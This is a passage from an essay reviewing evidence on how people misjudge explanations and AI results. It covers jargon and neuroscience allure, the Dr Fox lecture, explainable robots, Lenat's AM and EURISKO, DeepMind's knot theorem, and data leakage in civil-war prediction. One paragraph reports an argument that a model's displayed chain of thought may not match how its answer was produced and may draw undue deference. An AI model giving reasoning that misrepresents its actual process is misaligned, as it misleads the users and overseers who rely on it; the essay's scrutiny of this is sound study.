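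A meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite combined 60 experiments on laypeople and found that including neuroscience in an explanation raised its ratings by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a person who reads the version with neuroscience gives a higher rating than a person who reads the version without it about 57 per cent of the time, instead of 50. The effect was 0.28 of a standard deviation when experimenters asked how satisfying or good an explanation was or how well people felt they understood it, but only 0.09 when they asked whether people agreed with it or found it convincing. These figures may be a little high, because studies that found no effect are less likely to have been published.

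The difference between satisfaction and agreement helps explain some failed replications. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined ten of their own experiments with an earlier study that had reported that brain images were persuasive. They concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. Pictures also seem to add nothing to satisfaction. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) describes an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations more attractive, but an accompanying image made no further difference.

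A broader version of the claim has held up less well. In 2016 Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported that people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, even when the reference is irrelevant. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, a page in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, which failed. It also failed to find a clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, which had been particularly strong in the original, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect either. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) reports three failures, which are harder to dismiss because of their number and because the researchers registered their plans in advance. These studies measured credibility, which is probably closer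 to agreement than to satisfaction.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. Scientists were better at resisting irrelevant information in their own field than in other fields. A biologist who reviews an AI system, or a computer scientist who reviews its biological predictions, may therefore judge partly as a layperson.

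### A lecture about nothing

The best-known experiment in which eminent people failed to notice nonsense is also one of the weakest. In the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They coached him to give a warm, humorous lecture full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. Across three audiences, 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and other professionals gave him overwhelmingly favourable evaluations.

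The experimenters chose a topic that their highly educated audiences were unlikely to know anything about, so the lecture fooled experts only outside their expertise, as in the neuroscience experiments. They had no sensible lecture for comparison, audiences could answer the questions only with yes or no, and nobody tested what the audiences had learned. The lecture was also both obscure and charming, so we can't tell from the ratings which quality people liked.

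Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the study in 2014 with a more detailed questionnaire. People still enjoyed Dr Fox, but they said they had not really learned anything. At least some of the praise in the original study seems to have been for the performance, which its yes-or-no questionnaire could not separate from belief in the content.

### Long words and easy texts

Other experiments have found that readers think less of an author whose text is hard to read. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer published five experiments on the use of long words to sound clever. In the first, 71 Stanford undergraduates read application essays for graduate school. Oppenheimer had made some of the essays more complex by replacing ordinary words with the longest alternatives in a thesaurus. The more long words an essay contained, the less favourably the students judged it. In another experiment,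 readers thought the author of a simpler translation of Descartes more intelligent than the author of a more complex one. An awkward typeface had a similar effect, even though the words were the same.

Oppenheimer's explanation was fluency, the ease with which people process what they read. When a text is hard to read, they blame the author for some of the difficulty. His last experiment supported this. He printed the text with too little toner, which gave readers another reason for the difficulty, and they corrected for the poor print so strongly that they rated the author as more intelligent.

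Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues found an "easiness effect" in which laypeople who read an easy science text agreed with its claims more than people who read a harder text making the same claims. Readers of the easy text were also more confident in their own judgment and saw less need to consult an expert. They over-credit the claims too if the easy text leaves out complications that would have made an expert hesitate. A clear explanation of an AI system can therefore mislead people, just as an obscure one can, because readers may think that following the explanation qualifies them to judge the system.

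Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, set out to reconcile the two groups of findings. Studies that found benefits from jargon had usually added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were, while those that found harm had usually replaced plain words with it in fairly complete explanations and asked how easy they were to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo varied all of these factors in three experiments with about 735 people each.

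One of their questions was why some candy sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing it can produce visible light, and the jargon added that charged leptons collide and release the light as electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar creates static electricity, whose discharge gives off energy that the candy absorbs and re-emits as light. There was also a minimal explanation, somewhere between the two. The table shows how much jargon changed the average ratings:

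| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Ease of understanding, jargon added | Ease of understanding, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

(The changes of 0.10 or less are too small to distinguish from zero.)

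Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it made none of the explanations easier to understand. Without jargon, the average satisfaction rating was 2.81 for circular explanations and 4.40 for complete ones. Adding jargon raised the rating for circular explanations by 0.68, about two-fifths of that difference.

Cruz and Lombrozo think this happens because laypeople notice that a circular explanation has a gap, and then assume that the jargon fills it. In a further experiment with 1,014 people, jargon made circular explanations seem less "gappy", and this accounted for part of the increase in satisfaction. Made-up words such as "dryholysis" worked too, so readers can't have been learning anything from their meaning. The effect also appeared in fake social media posts, where each reader saw only one version. Jargon also made the author seem more expert, but that alone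 doesn't seem to explain the effect, because it did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

Oppenheimer's results fit this account fairly well, because he replaced short words with long ones in texts that already made sense. Eriksson's fit less well, because he added his equation to competent abstracts, where the table suggests it should have made no difference. An abstract leaves out most of a study's method, so perhaps the equation seemed to fill a gap, but nobody has tested this.

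The studies also differ in how readers judged the writer. Long words made writers seem less intelligent in Oppenheimer's study, while jargon made them seem more expert in Cruz and Lombrozo's. This is probably because Oppenheimer's readers could see that plainer words would have worked in the essays, whereas few laypeople can tell whether "base excision repair mechanisms", another phrase from Cruz and Lombrozo's study, has a plain equivalent. Readers may therefore take difficult language as a sign of expertise unless they can see that it is unnecessary.

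Scharrer's easiness effect can also exist alongside the attraction of jargon, because a reader can be more inclined to believe a simple text and still be more impressed by whoever wrote a hard one. In their first three experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made people more willing to defer to experts. Among the five things an evaluator might give credit for, believing the text is about whether the result is correct, while admiring the author is about what they could do on other problems.

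### Asking people to explain

People lose some of the false satisfaction when they try to explain the thing themselves. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the underlying mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

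Cruz and Lombrozo used the same idea with 512 people who had read circular explanations, some containing jargon. When people wrote their own explanations, their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42, while their satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. A follow-up question that the circular explanation couldn't answer also reduced the jargon's advantage, though some of it remained.

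Only 22 per cent of the good explanations written after reading jargon still contained any. A new group of 421 people then rated these explanations and preferred the ones that had kept the jargon. Jargon can therefore still impress people when it is repeated by a writer who never understood it. This could easily happen when a journalist reports an AI result from a press release.

### Robots that think out loud

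The experiments above varied what people read about a phenomenon, whereas *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people judged machines. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically but "thought out loud" in different ways. One explained its actions in ordinary language, another described its actions without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers.

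The numbers were Q-values, estimates of how much reward each available action will eventually bring. Participants did not know this, or which number belonged to which action. Even someone who did know could have learned only which action the robot rated highest, not why.

People with a background in AI understood this robot least and judged it to be the more intelligent. One said that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Many also thought the numbers would later help them predict the robot's actions or correct its mistakes, although Q-values can't reveal the cause of a failure. People without an AI background took the robot's "cryptic incomprehensibility" itself as a sign that it must be intelligent. This closely matches Sperber's account of readers of gurus, except that these people had no crowd of admirers to encourage them.

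The robots behaved identically, so their performance gave no reason to rank one above another. This makes the study a cleaner test of over-crediting than most real cases, where an obscure system may also be better. A background in AI did not stop people from over-crediting, but it was broader than the expertise of the neuroscientists who resisted irrelevant neuroscience. Someone who recognised the unlabelled Q-values might have been less impressed. Ehsan and Riedl give quotations rather than ratings, so their account is better evidence of how people reasoned than of how common that reasoning was.

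Today's AI models often display a chain of thought, which is the text a model generates before its answer, or a summary of that text. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display encourages people to defer to AI. Because it resembles human deliberation, users come to think the system can exercise judgment. If they also believe it knows more than they do, they have a reason to adopt its judgment in place of their own. The displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer.

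Lack and colleagues make this argument without an experiment of their own, and they say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They cite earlier work suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. This is good evidence that people trust some explanations more than they should. But most chains of thought are better than a random explanation, since they may contain a mistake that an attentive reader can spot. An experiment on whether displayed reasoning misleads people should include both right and wrong answers. If the reasoning makes people trust the right answers more and the wrong ones less, a general rise in trust is not a concern.

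### Fortune-telling and magic

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested belief in a fictitious AI system. Its 238 participants filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. They then received made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

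People generally found the predictions convincing. Lee and colleagues fitted a model to the ratings and estimated that a typical participant would rate the validity of a favourable AI prediction at about 5.1 out of 7. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 lower, and predictions from personality psychology scored about the same as those from AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 lower than favourable ones, so ratings depended more on whether a prediction was favourable than on whether it came from AI or astrology.

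People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. This may be partly because some people give high ratings to everything, but a separate scale of paranormal belief, with scores from 15 to 95, also predicted belief in the AI. Each point on that scale was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in perceived validity, or roughly 1.6 points between the lowest and highest scores. A positive attitude to AI predicted a difference of similar size. An analytical style of thinking was not clearly related to belief in the AI, though the estimated association was slightly positive.

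The participants had no track record, error rate or anything else to check. The study therefore shows what people assume when they have only the source and the message. It doesn't show that they would keep believing an AI system that was repeatedly wrong.

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people with lower AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI. Their 2025 article in the *Journal of Marketing* combined data from many countries with six further studies. People with lower literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. The link between lower literacy and receptivity weakened or reversed for tasks that do not seem especially human, such as analysing test results.

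Tully and her colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy tended to rate AI as less capable and less ethical than others did, and to fear it more. These people still wanted to use AI, but wanting to use it doesn't mean they overestimated it. To find out whether low literacy leads to misplaced trust, researchers would need to compare people's beliefs about a system with how well it actually works.

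### Giving algorithms too little credit

Research on algorithm aversion makes that comparison and provides the best experimental evidence of under-crediting. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own. In some of the studies, the forecasts used application data to predict how well business students would do. Participants earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate.

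The model made better forecasts than the humans but still made mistakes. People who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence faster in a model than in a person who made the same kind of mistake.

The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that the aversion is partly about control, and that explaining the method better might not remove it.

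Other experiments have found the opposite. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical numerical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants generally gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. They had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas the aversion in Dietvorst's studies appeared after people had. People may therefore start with too much confidence in an algorithm and overreact when it fails. An AI company would then benefit from showing only its successes, and might get less credit than it deserves if it also published its failures.

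Logg and her colleagues found that national security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave less weight to algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Specialists in the neuroscience experiments were similarly hard to impress, but they were right to ignore information that added nothing, whereas the forecasters discounted useful advice.

### What a five-minute rating can show

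These experiments are good at isolating causes. If an abstract gets higher ratings from readers randomly assigned to see one extra sentence, the sentence is responsible. Causes can almost never be separated this way in real cases, because an impressive AI result usually comes with a famous company, a persuasive press release and some merit. But because the experiments exclude such influences, they can show that obscurity affects evaluators who don't know the source without showing how much it matters to those who know its reputation or track record.

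Most participants also had little to lose. A person who rates an abstract 60 instead of 55 has made no decision. In the neuroscience experiments, outcomes closer to a decision, such as agreement, changed much less than satisfaction did. The effect is also stronger when people compare the versions side by side, and real evaluators rarely see the same research with and without its equations.

Unlike the people rating abstracts, an expert reviewer can ask for the data, try a few cases, look for the step that would fail if the claim were false, or admit that she is the wrong person to judge the work and pass it to someone else. Hardy did some of this when he tried to prove Ramanujan's formulas. An experiment with a short text and a rating scale cannot measure how much these actions reduce the effect of a meaningless equation.

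But expert review often begins with something like a five-minute rating. Many conferences select research from short abstracts, as Eriksson told his participants. Reviewers also often judge work outside their own speciality, where the neuroscience studies suggest that a scientist's training protects less. Being able to ask questions is not enough if the evaluator can't judge the answers. Dr Fox took questions after his lecture, and the experimenters had coached him to answer with the same double talk.

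## The Automated Mathematician, a program that impressed before it was understood

Unlike the people in those experiments, who had a short text and a few minutes, computer scientists had years to study AM, the Automated Mathematician, and could read a thesis of more than 300 pages describing it. Douglas Lenat wrote the program for his doctorate at Stanford University in 1976. It started with simple ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes and two famous conjectures.

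AM impressed demanding judges. Lenat's doctoral committee included Donald Knuth and Allen Newell, two of the leading computer scientists of the time, and in 1977 he won the Computers and Thought Award, a major prize in AI. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". But no generation of automated mathematicians followed, and Lenat himself needed several years to work out why AM had succeeded.

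### How AM worked

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that started with 115 concepts, such as set, equality and union, but not number or proof. Each concept was a data structure with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples, generalisations and a score for its worth. Most slots were empty at first. AM only filled them in, which sometimes created a new concept with more empty slots.

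About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. One, for example, was to consider generalising a concept if it had very few examples. Another was to create a new concept for the overlap when some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of another.

The rules added their proposed tasks to an agenda ranked by priority. Each task came with reasons, and a task that several rules proposed for different reasons moved up the agenda. AM took the top task, ran the rules relevant to it and went back to the agenda. Lenat wrote, "This is the whole control structure!" AM was not trying to prove a particular theorem, so it kept going until it ran out of time or memory.

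### From divisors to primes

The thesis prints part of a run. AM had reached numbers at Task 44 and multiplication at Task 57, and by Task 65 it had a concept for the divisors of a number. It then went through these steps:

1. Task 65 worked out the divisors of 26 numbers. The divisors of 6, for example, are 1, 2, 3 and 6.
2. Task 66 came from a rule that recommends looking at extreme cases, which here meant numbers with very few divisors. AM found no numbers with 0 divisors, one number with 1 divisor, 24 numbers with 2 and 11 with 3.
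3. AM picked 49 at random from the numbers with three divisors and looked up which other concepts it belonged to. It was odd and it was a perfect square. The other ten numbers were all squares too, but they were not all odd.
4. Task 67 took the square roots of these numbers, and every root had exactly two divisors. The converse also held in every example. AM put the chance of a coincidence below 1 in 1,000 and raised its interest score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600.

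AM had no name for numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes, until the user typed an instruction to call them "Primes". By Task 80 the program had also found that, in all its examples, each number above 1 was the product of exactly one collection of primes. This is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which AM had no way to prove.

AM then printed that it suspected this conjecture might be very useful. According to a footnote, the remark came from a ready-made note that a rule had attached to the concept of primes when AM created it. The note said that conjectures connecting the new concept with division or multiplication would be interesting and probably useful. Without that explanation, the remark looks like mathematical taste.

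Lenat warned that AM's apparent command of English was an illusion and that most of its phrases were "mere tokens". AM could check whether two of its reasons were the same sentence, but could do nothing else with them. He also said that he had touched up the wording of the transcript and cut the boring or tangential tasks. When he wrote that AM became "very excited", he apologised in a footnote for the anthropomorphism and explained that it meant the top task had a priority of at least 700 out of 1,000. Careful readers therefore had plenty of warning, but people are much more likely to remember the transcript than the footnotes.

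In one experiment, Lenat made AM alternate between its top task and a randomly chosen one. This only halved its speed, about what one would expect if the random tasks accomplished nothing. But he reported that the change "totally destroys its credibility as a rational researcher" in the eyes of the person watching. People were apparently judging AM's intelligence largely by the order in which it did things.

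### What it produced

By Lenat's own count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. He considered about 130 of them acceptable, meaning a mathematician might have looked into them, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". One of these tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into an unrelated set. Another was the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. Lenat counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of stupid misdirection.

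Lenat's chapter reports more than most demonstrations do, because it includes the failures. When he revised it as *Evaluating AM* (1978), he kept the counts of concepts but marked for omission the comparison of insight with misdirection, his verdict that AM fell far below a mathematician's standards, and some of his praise. The counts were his own judgements. He pointed out that outsiders could rate AM's transcripts, as psychiatrists had rated those of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, but nobody had done so.

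In his thesis, Lenat called two of AM's ideas "totally new and unexpected". One was maximally divisible numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat was unhappy that AM spent so long on these numbers, because he felt sure that primes were far more valuable. But the program's rules kept giving the maximally divisible numbers high priority, partly because they were the opposite extreme to primes. AM factored them and found a regularity, from which Lenat developed a small theory by hand. He later learned that Ramanujan had published the same definition and found the same regularity in 1915.

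The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) to angles. Any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees, if 0 and 1 count as primes. Lenat called this esoteric at best.

AM's rediscovery of maximally divisible numbers is better evidence of what it could do than its rediscovery of primes, because Lenat had never heard of maximally divisible numbers when he wrote AM's rules. He already knew about primes and, as he noted, might unconsciously have written rules that led to them.

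He was less careful when summarizing AM's results. The opening chapter says AM found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own. The evaluation chapter says a couple of its ideas were new to mankind, just after explaining that Ramanujan had found one of them first. Both admirers and sceptics could therefore have quoted the thesis accurately to support their views.

### Ritchie and Hanna's objections

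In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate their argument that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave other researchers no stable base to build on. They said AM's techniques were somewhat obscure "in spite of the impressive performance".

They compared Lenat's general account of the program with his detailed list of rules and found that the two didn't match. The general account described AM as a collection of separate rules run by a very simple loop. But some rules applied only "after trying to" do something else, so they depended on a history that the loop didn't seem to keep. Other rules appeared to be mixed in with the code that controlled the program.

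Some of the rules were also too vague to run as written. Rule 218 applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", and Rule 129 replaced a value with a "very similar" one, but neither rule defined similarity. Judging similarity may have been the hard part of the problem, and the thesis didn't describe the code that did it.

The user could also influence what AM explored, because Rule 2 raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned. Lenat said that all the discoveries in the thesis came from unguided runs, and he may well have given AM no directions. But if naming a set "Primes" counted as mentioning it, the user could have steered the program unintentionally.

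Lenat drafted a point-by-point reply in 1982. He accepted several pages of the objections as exactly right and admitted to some sloppiness, though he thought the critics' success in guessing the correct answers showed that the thesis was not too sloppy. He also filled in details that they had found missing:

- When the priority of the top task fell below a threshold, AM ran a separate list of rules to suggest new tasks.
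- For each task, AM ran the relevant rules twice and kept a detailed record, so a rule could depend on whether others had failed.
- Several of the published rules were often a single lump of code, so by that measure AM had about 150 rules, some of them very large.

He insisted that he had described the control structure accurately and that the complexity was in the rules. But these details go well beyond the loop he had called the whole control structure. His most important concession was that the obscure parts, which dealt with writing and testing tiny programs in the programming language Lisp, were central to how AM worked. He now called this writing and testing a fundamental source of AM's power. He wished his critics had picked someone else's program to make their point, but he agreed with their general moral about reporting research.

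Lenat had already heard a similar complaint from a colleague about a later paper. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, Bobrow (1981) told him that the paper read like a funding proposal and that its results were "obscured by the rampant verbiage".

### Why short Lisp programs look like mathematics

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a fuller explanation in their 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They shifted much of the credit from AM's heuristics to the way it represented concepts. AM stored each definition as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering these programs. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so a small change to a program that defines one mathematical idea often produces a definition of another.

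The step from sets to numbers is a good example. A program can test whether two lists are equal like this:

equal(A, B): either both lists are empty, or neither is, their first items match, and equal(rest of A, rest of B)

If we delete the requirement that the first items match, we get:

same(A, B): either both lists are empty, or neither is, and same(rest of A, rest of B)

This new program no longer compares the contents of the lists. It returns true for (a, b, c) and (x, y, z), or any other two lists of the same length, so a single deletion has turned a test of equality into a test of equal length. An operation called CANONIZE then replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so that all lists of three items became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) is now the same as adding 2 and 3.

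Lenat and his co-author conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated mathematics. They thought this was an interesting discovery and wanted to look for languages that would do the same for other subjects. They also asked where the meaning of AM's concepts came from. Some of it came from Lenat, who read rows of Ts as numbers. His reading had a basis, because lists of Ts do behave like numbers when a program joins or compares them.

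Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, thought this explanation was correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one rewriting step from AM's starting point and divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both, along with a great deal of rubbish. Haase thought AM's real achievement was defining concepts along the way, which let it focus its search and identify later finds as interesting. He was writing his own program, Cyrano, based on Lenat's ideas. It also got from sets to numbers, which is some independent evidence that this part of AM's success was real.

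Haase's later paper was more critical of CANONIZE. AM used it only once, to reach numbers, and AM's best work depended on that step. Lenat had said it would be unfair to give AM guidance that could help in only one situation, so the single use looks suspicious. Haase's more innocent explanation was that Lenat had programmed CANONIZE to handle a few simple changes to lists, and that it couldn't do anything with the numbers it had produced.

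The obvious test of how much the heuristics contributed was to remove them one at a time and see which discoveries disappeared. Lenat considered this but decided to wait until AM was more developed. In other experiments, he removed the concept of equality, and AM never reached numbers. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM did noticeably worse but still worked. He also added some basic geometry without any new heuristics, and AM came up with congruent and similar triangles. This suggests that the heuristics were fairly general, although geometry is still mathematics and AM still wrote its definitions in Lisp.

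Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, later pointed out that nobody had established why AM succeeded or why it stopped. Lenat had given one explanation in his thesis and another in 1984, and no experiment had decided between them. Some recent machine-learning results have raised the same question about which part of a system was responsible for its success.

### EURISKO

AM did worse the further it got from its starting concepts. It never found fractions, for example, and it dropped exponentiation after finding none of its obvious properties. In his thesis, Lenat attributed this decline to a shortage of heuristics for the new concepts. The remedy seemed to be a program that could discover heuristics the way AM had discovered mathematics, and he called this program EURISKO.

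Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that adding heuristics as one more subject for the Automated Mathematician (AM) to explore had looked straightforward but turned out to be much harder. The changes that had turned one mathematical definition into another almost always made a good heuristic useless, or worse. Each heuristic was a large piece of Lisp code, and Lisp was not naturally suited to heuristics as it was to mathematics. Lenat had written every line of AM, but he drew the wrong conclusion from its success and worked out the real reason for it only while struggling with this problem.

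Lenat's solution was a new language that divided each heuristic among dozens of slots, so that a small change would usually produce another meaningful heuristic. Lisp had given AM this property by luck, but people had to build it into EURISKO through both design and trial and error.

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships. The journalist George Johnson reported that it easily won a 1981 tournament and became the top-ranked player in the United States, using principles it had discovered "with some help from its inventor". It won again the next year under changed rules.

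Lenat gave the program substantial help. He left it running overnight and went through the results in the morning, removing errors and unpromising heuristics. He credited about 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. Nobody can measure such a split exactly, but it is a much more modest claim than that a computer taught itself to beat the country's best players. The tournament was a good independent test of the fleet, because the other players were trying to destroy it, but it couldn't show which parts of the design came from Lenat and which from EURISKO.

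For decades, outsiders could not examine EURISKO's code. Lenat had invited readers of his thesis to copy AM from a Stanford computer, but he was much more protective of EURISKO and later said he had kept no copies of either. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found both in an archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected them during his lifetime. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) describes the search. Another programmer has since got EURISKO running, and *EURISKO* (seveno4) gives instructions for running it. Researchers can now see what the program does, though repeating its tournament wins would take much more than getting it to run.

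### Where the over-crediting lay

AM did produce the concepts in the thesis. Most were at least reasonable, and a few would have pleased any mathematics student who discovered them independently. People mainly misjudged AM's method and how well it would do on other problems. They saw rules of thumb lead AM to prime numbers and concluded that rules of thumb were a general method for discovery.

The run in the thesis was poor evidence that AM's heuristics worked in general. AM would probably have found primes if they did, but it might also have found them just because Lisp happened to suit elementary mathematics. A subject with no natural connection to Lisp was a much better test, and AM's method failed when Lenat applied it to one such subject, heuristics.

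This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM had climbed only a few levels from its starting point and could not go on indefinitely, and that its best ideas came to fruition only when a person developed them. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that AM had attracted much attention as an apparent breakthrough in computer creativity, but very little later work built on it. The lack of later work should have worried people sooner, because if a method is as general as it looks, other researchers should be able to reproduce and extend it.

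AM deserves credit even though we can now explain part of its success. Lisp made good concepts easier to reach, but AM still had to choose which of them to pursue, and with maximally divisible numbers its rules led it to a better choice than Lenat would have made.

AM's history doesn't show how often impressive programs disappoint. People still write about AM because it was famous and then stalled, and because its author documented its failures unusually well and spent years trying to explain them. A program that impressed people and then lived up to its promise would have been less likely to attract a critique like Ritchie and Hanna's. AM's failure to progress is also weak evidence about computers in general, since they did eventually find important new mathematics by very different methods.

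## Machine-learning results that were credited first and examined later

Most recent AI results come from machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Lenat took years to work out why AM had succeeded. Critics of machine-learning results have sometimes found the weakness within hours, but an error in one influential study persisted for more than five years, despite two published critiques and a reply.

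### Two theorems and a neural network

DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021) opens with Ramanujan, who saw patterns that no one else could, and then announces two new theorems that mathematicians had found with the help of machine learning. One is about knots, and the other is in representation theory, a branch of algebra. DeepMind called them the first significant mathematical discoveries made with machine learning, citing the leading mathematicians who had reviewed the work. *Nature* published the research, and the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy compared the experience to Galileo picking up a telescope. Some headlines went further, including one about an AI that could create "brand new math theorems".

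Within ten days, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) set out step by step, in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, what the AI had done. In the knot project, the mathematicians wanted to connect a knot's signature, a whole number calculated from how the knot crosses itself and twists, with measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. They chose about twelve of these measurements, used specialised software to calculate them for 2.7 million knots, and trained a neural network to predict the signature from them.

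The network was right 78 per cent of the time, so there was some connection. Standard tools for analysing networks showed that three of the numbers did nearly all the work. These were a real number λ and the two parts of a complex number μ, which the mathematicians combined into a quantity they called the natural slope:

slope = the real part of λ/μ

The signature was roughly half the slope, and the slope alone predicted it as accurately as all the measurements together. The mathematicians then guessed a precise relationship, found counterexamples in a type of knot they thought might violate it, and proved a revised version.

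Davis divided the project into eleven steps and found that two of them used machine learning. He thought conventional statistics would probably have picked out the same three numbers, though he didn't test this. The slope is a ratio, so fitting a straight line to the original measurements might have missed it. He gave the AI much more credit for the theorem in representation theory, where the network identified a feature the mathematicians had not expected to matter, although neither network suggested or proved a theorem.

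Davis also argued that the work was famous entirely because it involved AI, not because of its merits as pure mathematics. Everyone who took part, including the mathematicians, therefore had an incentive to play up the AI's role. This is a good reason to check how large the role was, but it isn't evidence that anyone exaggerated. Davis assumed that the *Nature* paper described the tools accurately. He also said he was not an expert in any of the three fields involved, and counted himself among the critics of deep learning.

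The two sides agree about most of what happened. DeepMind said its methods had "guided" Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope, while Davis thought they had only shown him which features seemed important. The *Nature* paper conceded that the approach needs large datasets and patterns that show up in examples small enough to calculate. Nobody disputed that the theorems were correct or new. The headlines gave the method too much credit, and Davis doubted that the success would carry over to many other problems.

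### Predicting civil wars

Data leakage occurs when a model has access, in training or testing, to information it would not have in real use, which makes its score too high. Political science provides an unusually well-documented example.

In 2016 David Muchlinski and three colleagues reported in the journal *Political Analysis* that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, predicted outbreaks of civil war much better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. The journal's editor called the article "important and influential" in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill 2018). By then two sets of critics had independently found problems with it. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018), admitting that two graphs were wrong. They also said that a team member had posted the wrong code and data for one test and then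 lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the test, got similar results and stood by their findings.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) examined the code and found a more serious problem that both critiques had missed. Over 95 per cent of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the model's 90 variables had no values at all. Muchlinski and his colleagues had filled the gaps with software that estimates missing values from the rest of the data, but they ran it on the training and test data together and let it use the record of whether a war broke out. The software therefore tended to fill in each case with values typical of its outcome, war or peace, and the random forest could largely infer the outcome from those values.

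Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the effect with invented data. They deleted some values of a single economic variable, filled in the gaps the same way, and had a random forest predict war from that variable. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared.

They found leakage in three other studies of civil war. The table compares each study's best machine-learning score with its best score from logistic regression, before and after the correction. In the first three rows, the score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace, so guessing scores 0.5. In the last row, it is the share of correct predictions.

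| Study | Machine learning, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Machine learning, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The study by Kaufman and colleagues included variables that revealed the outcome, such as the estimated length of the war. After the correction, its models did no better than a rule that predicts the same outcome as the previous year, which scored 0.975.

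In their reply, Muchlinski and his colleagues cited studies by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang as support. Both studies had reused the dataset with the gaps already filled in, so they repeated the error. Wang, though one of the critics, had confirmed the main claim in this way. The three papers were therefore not independent checks of the claim.

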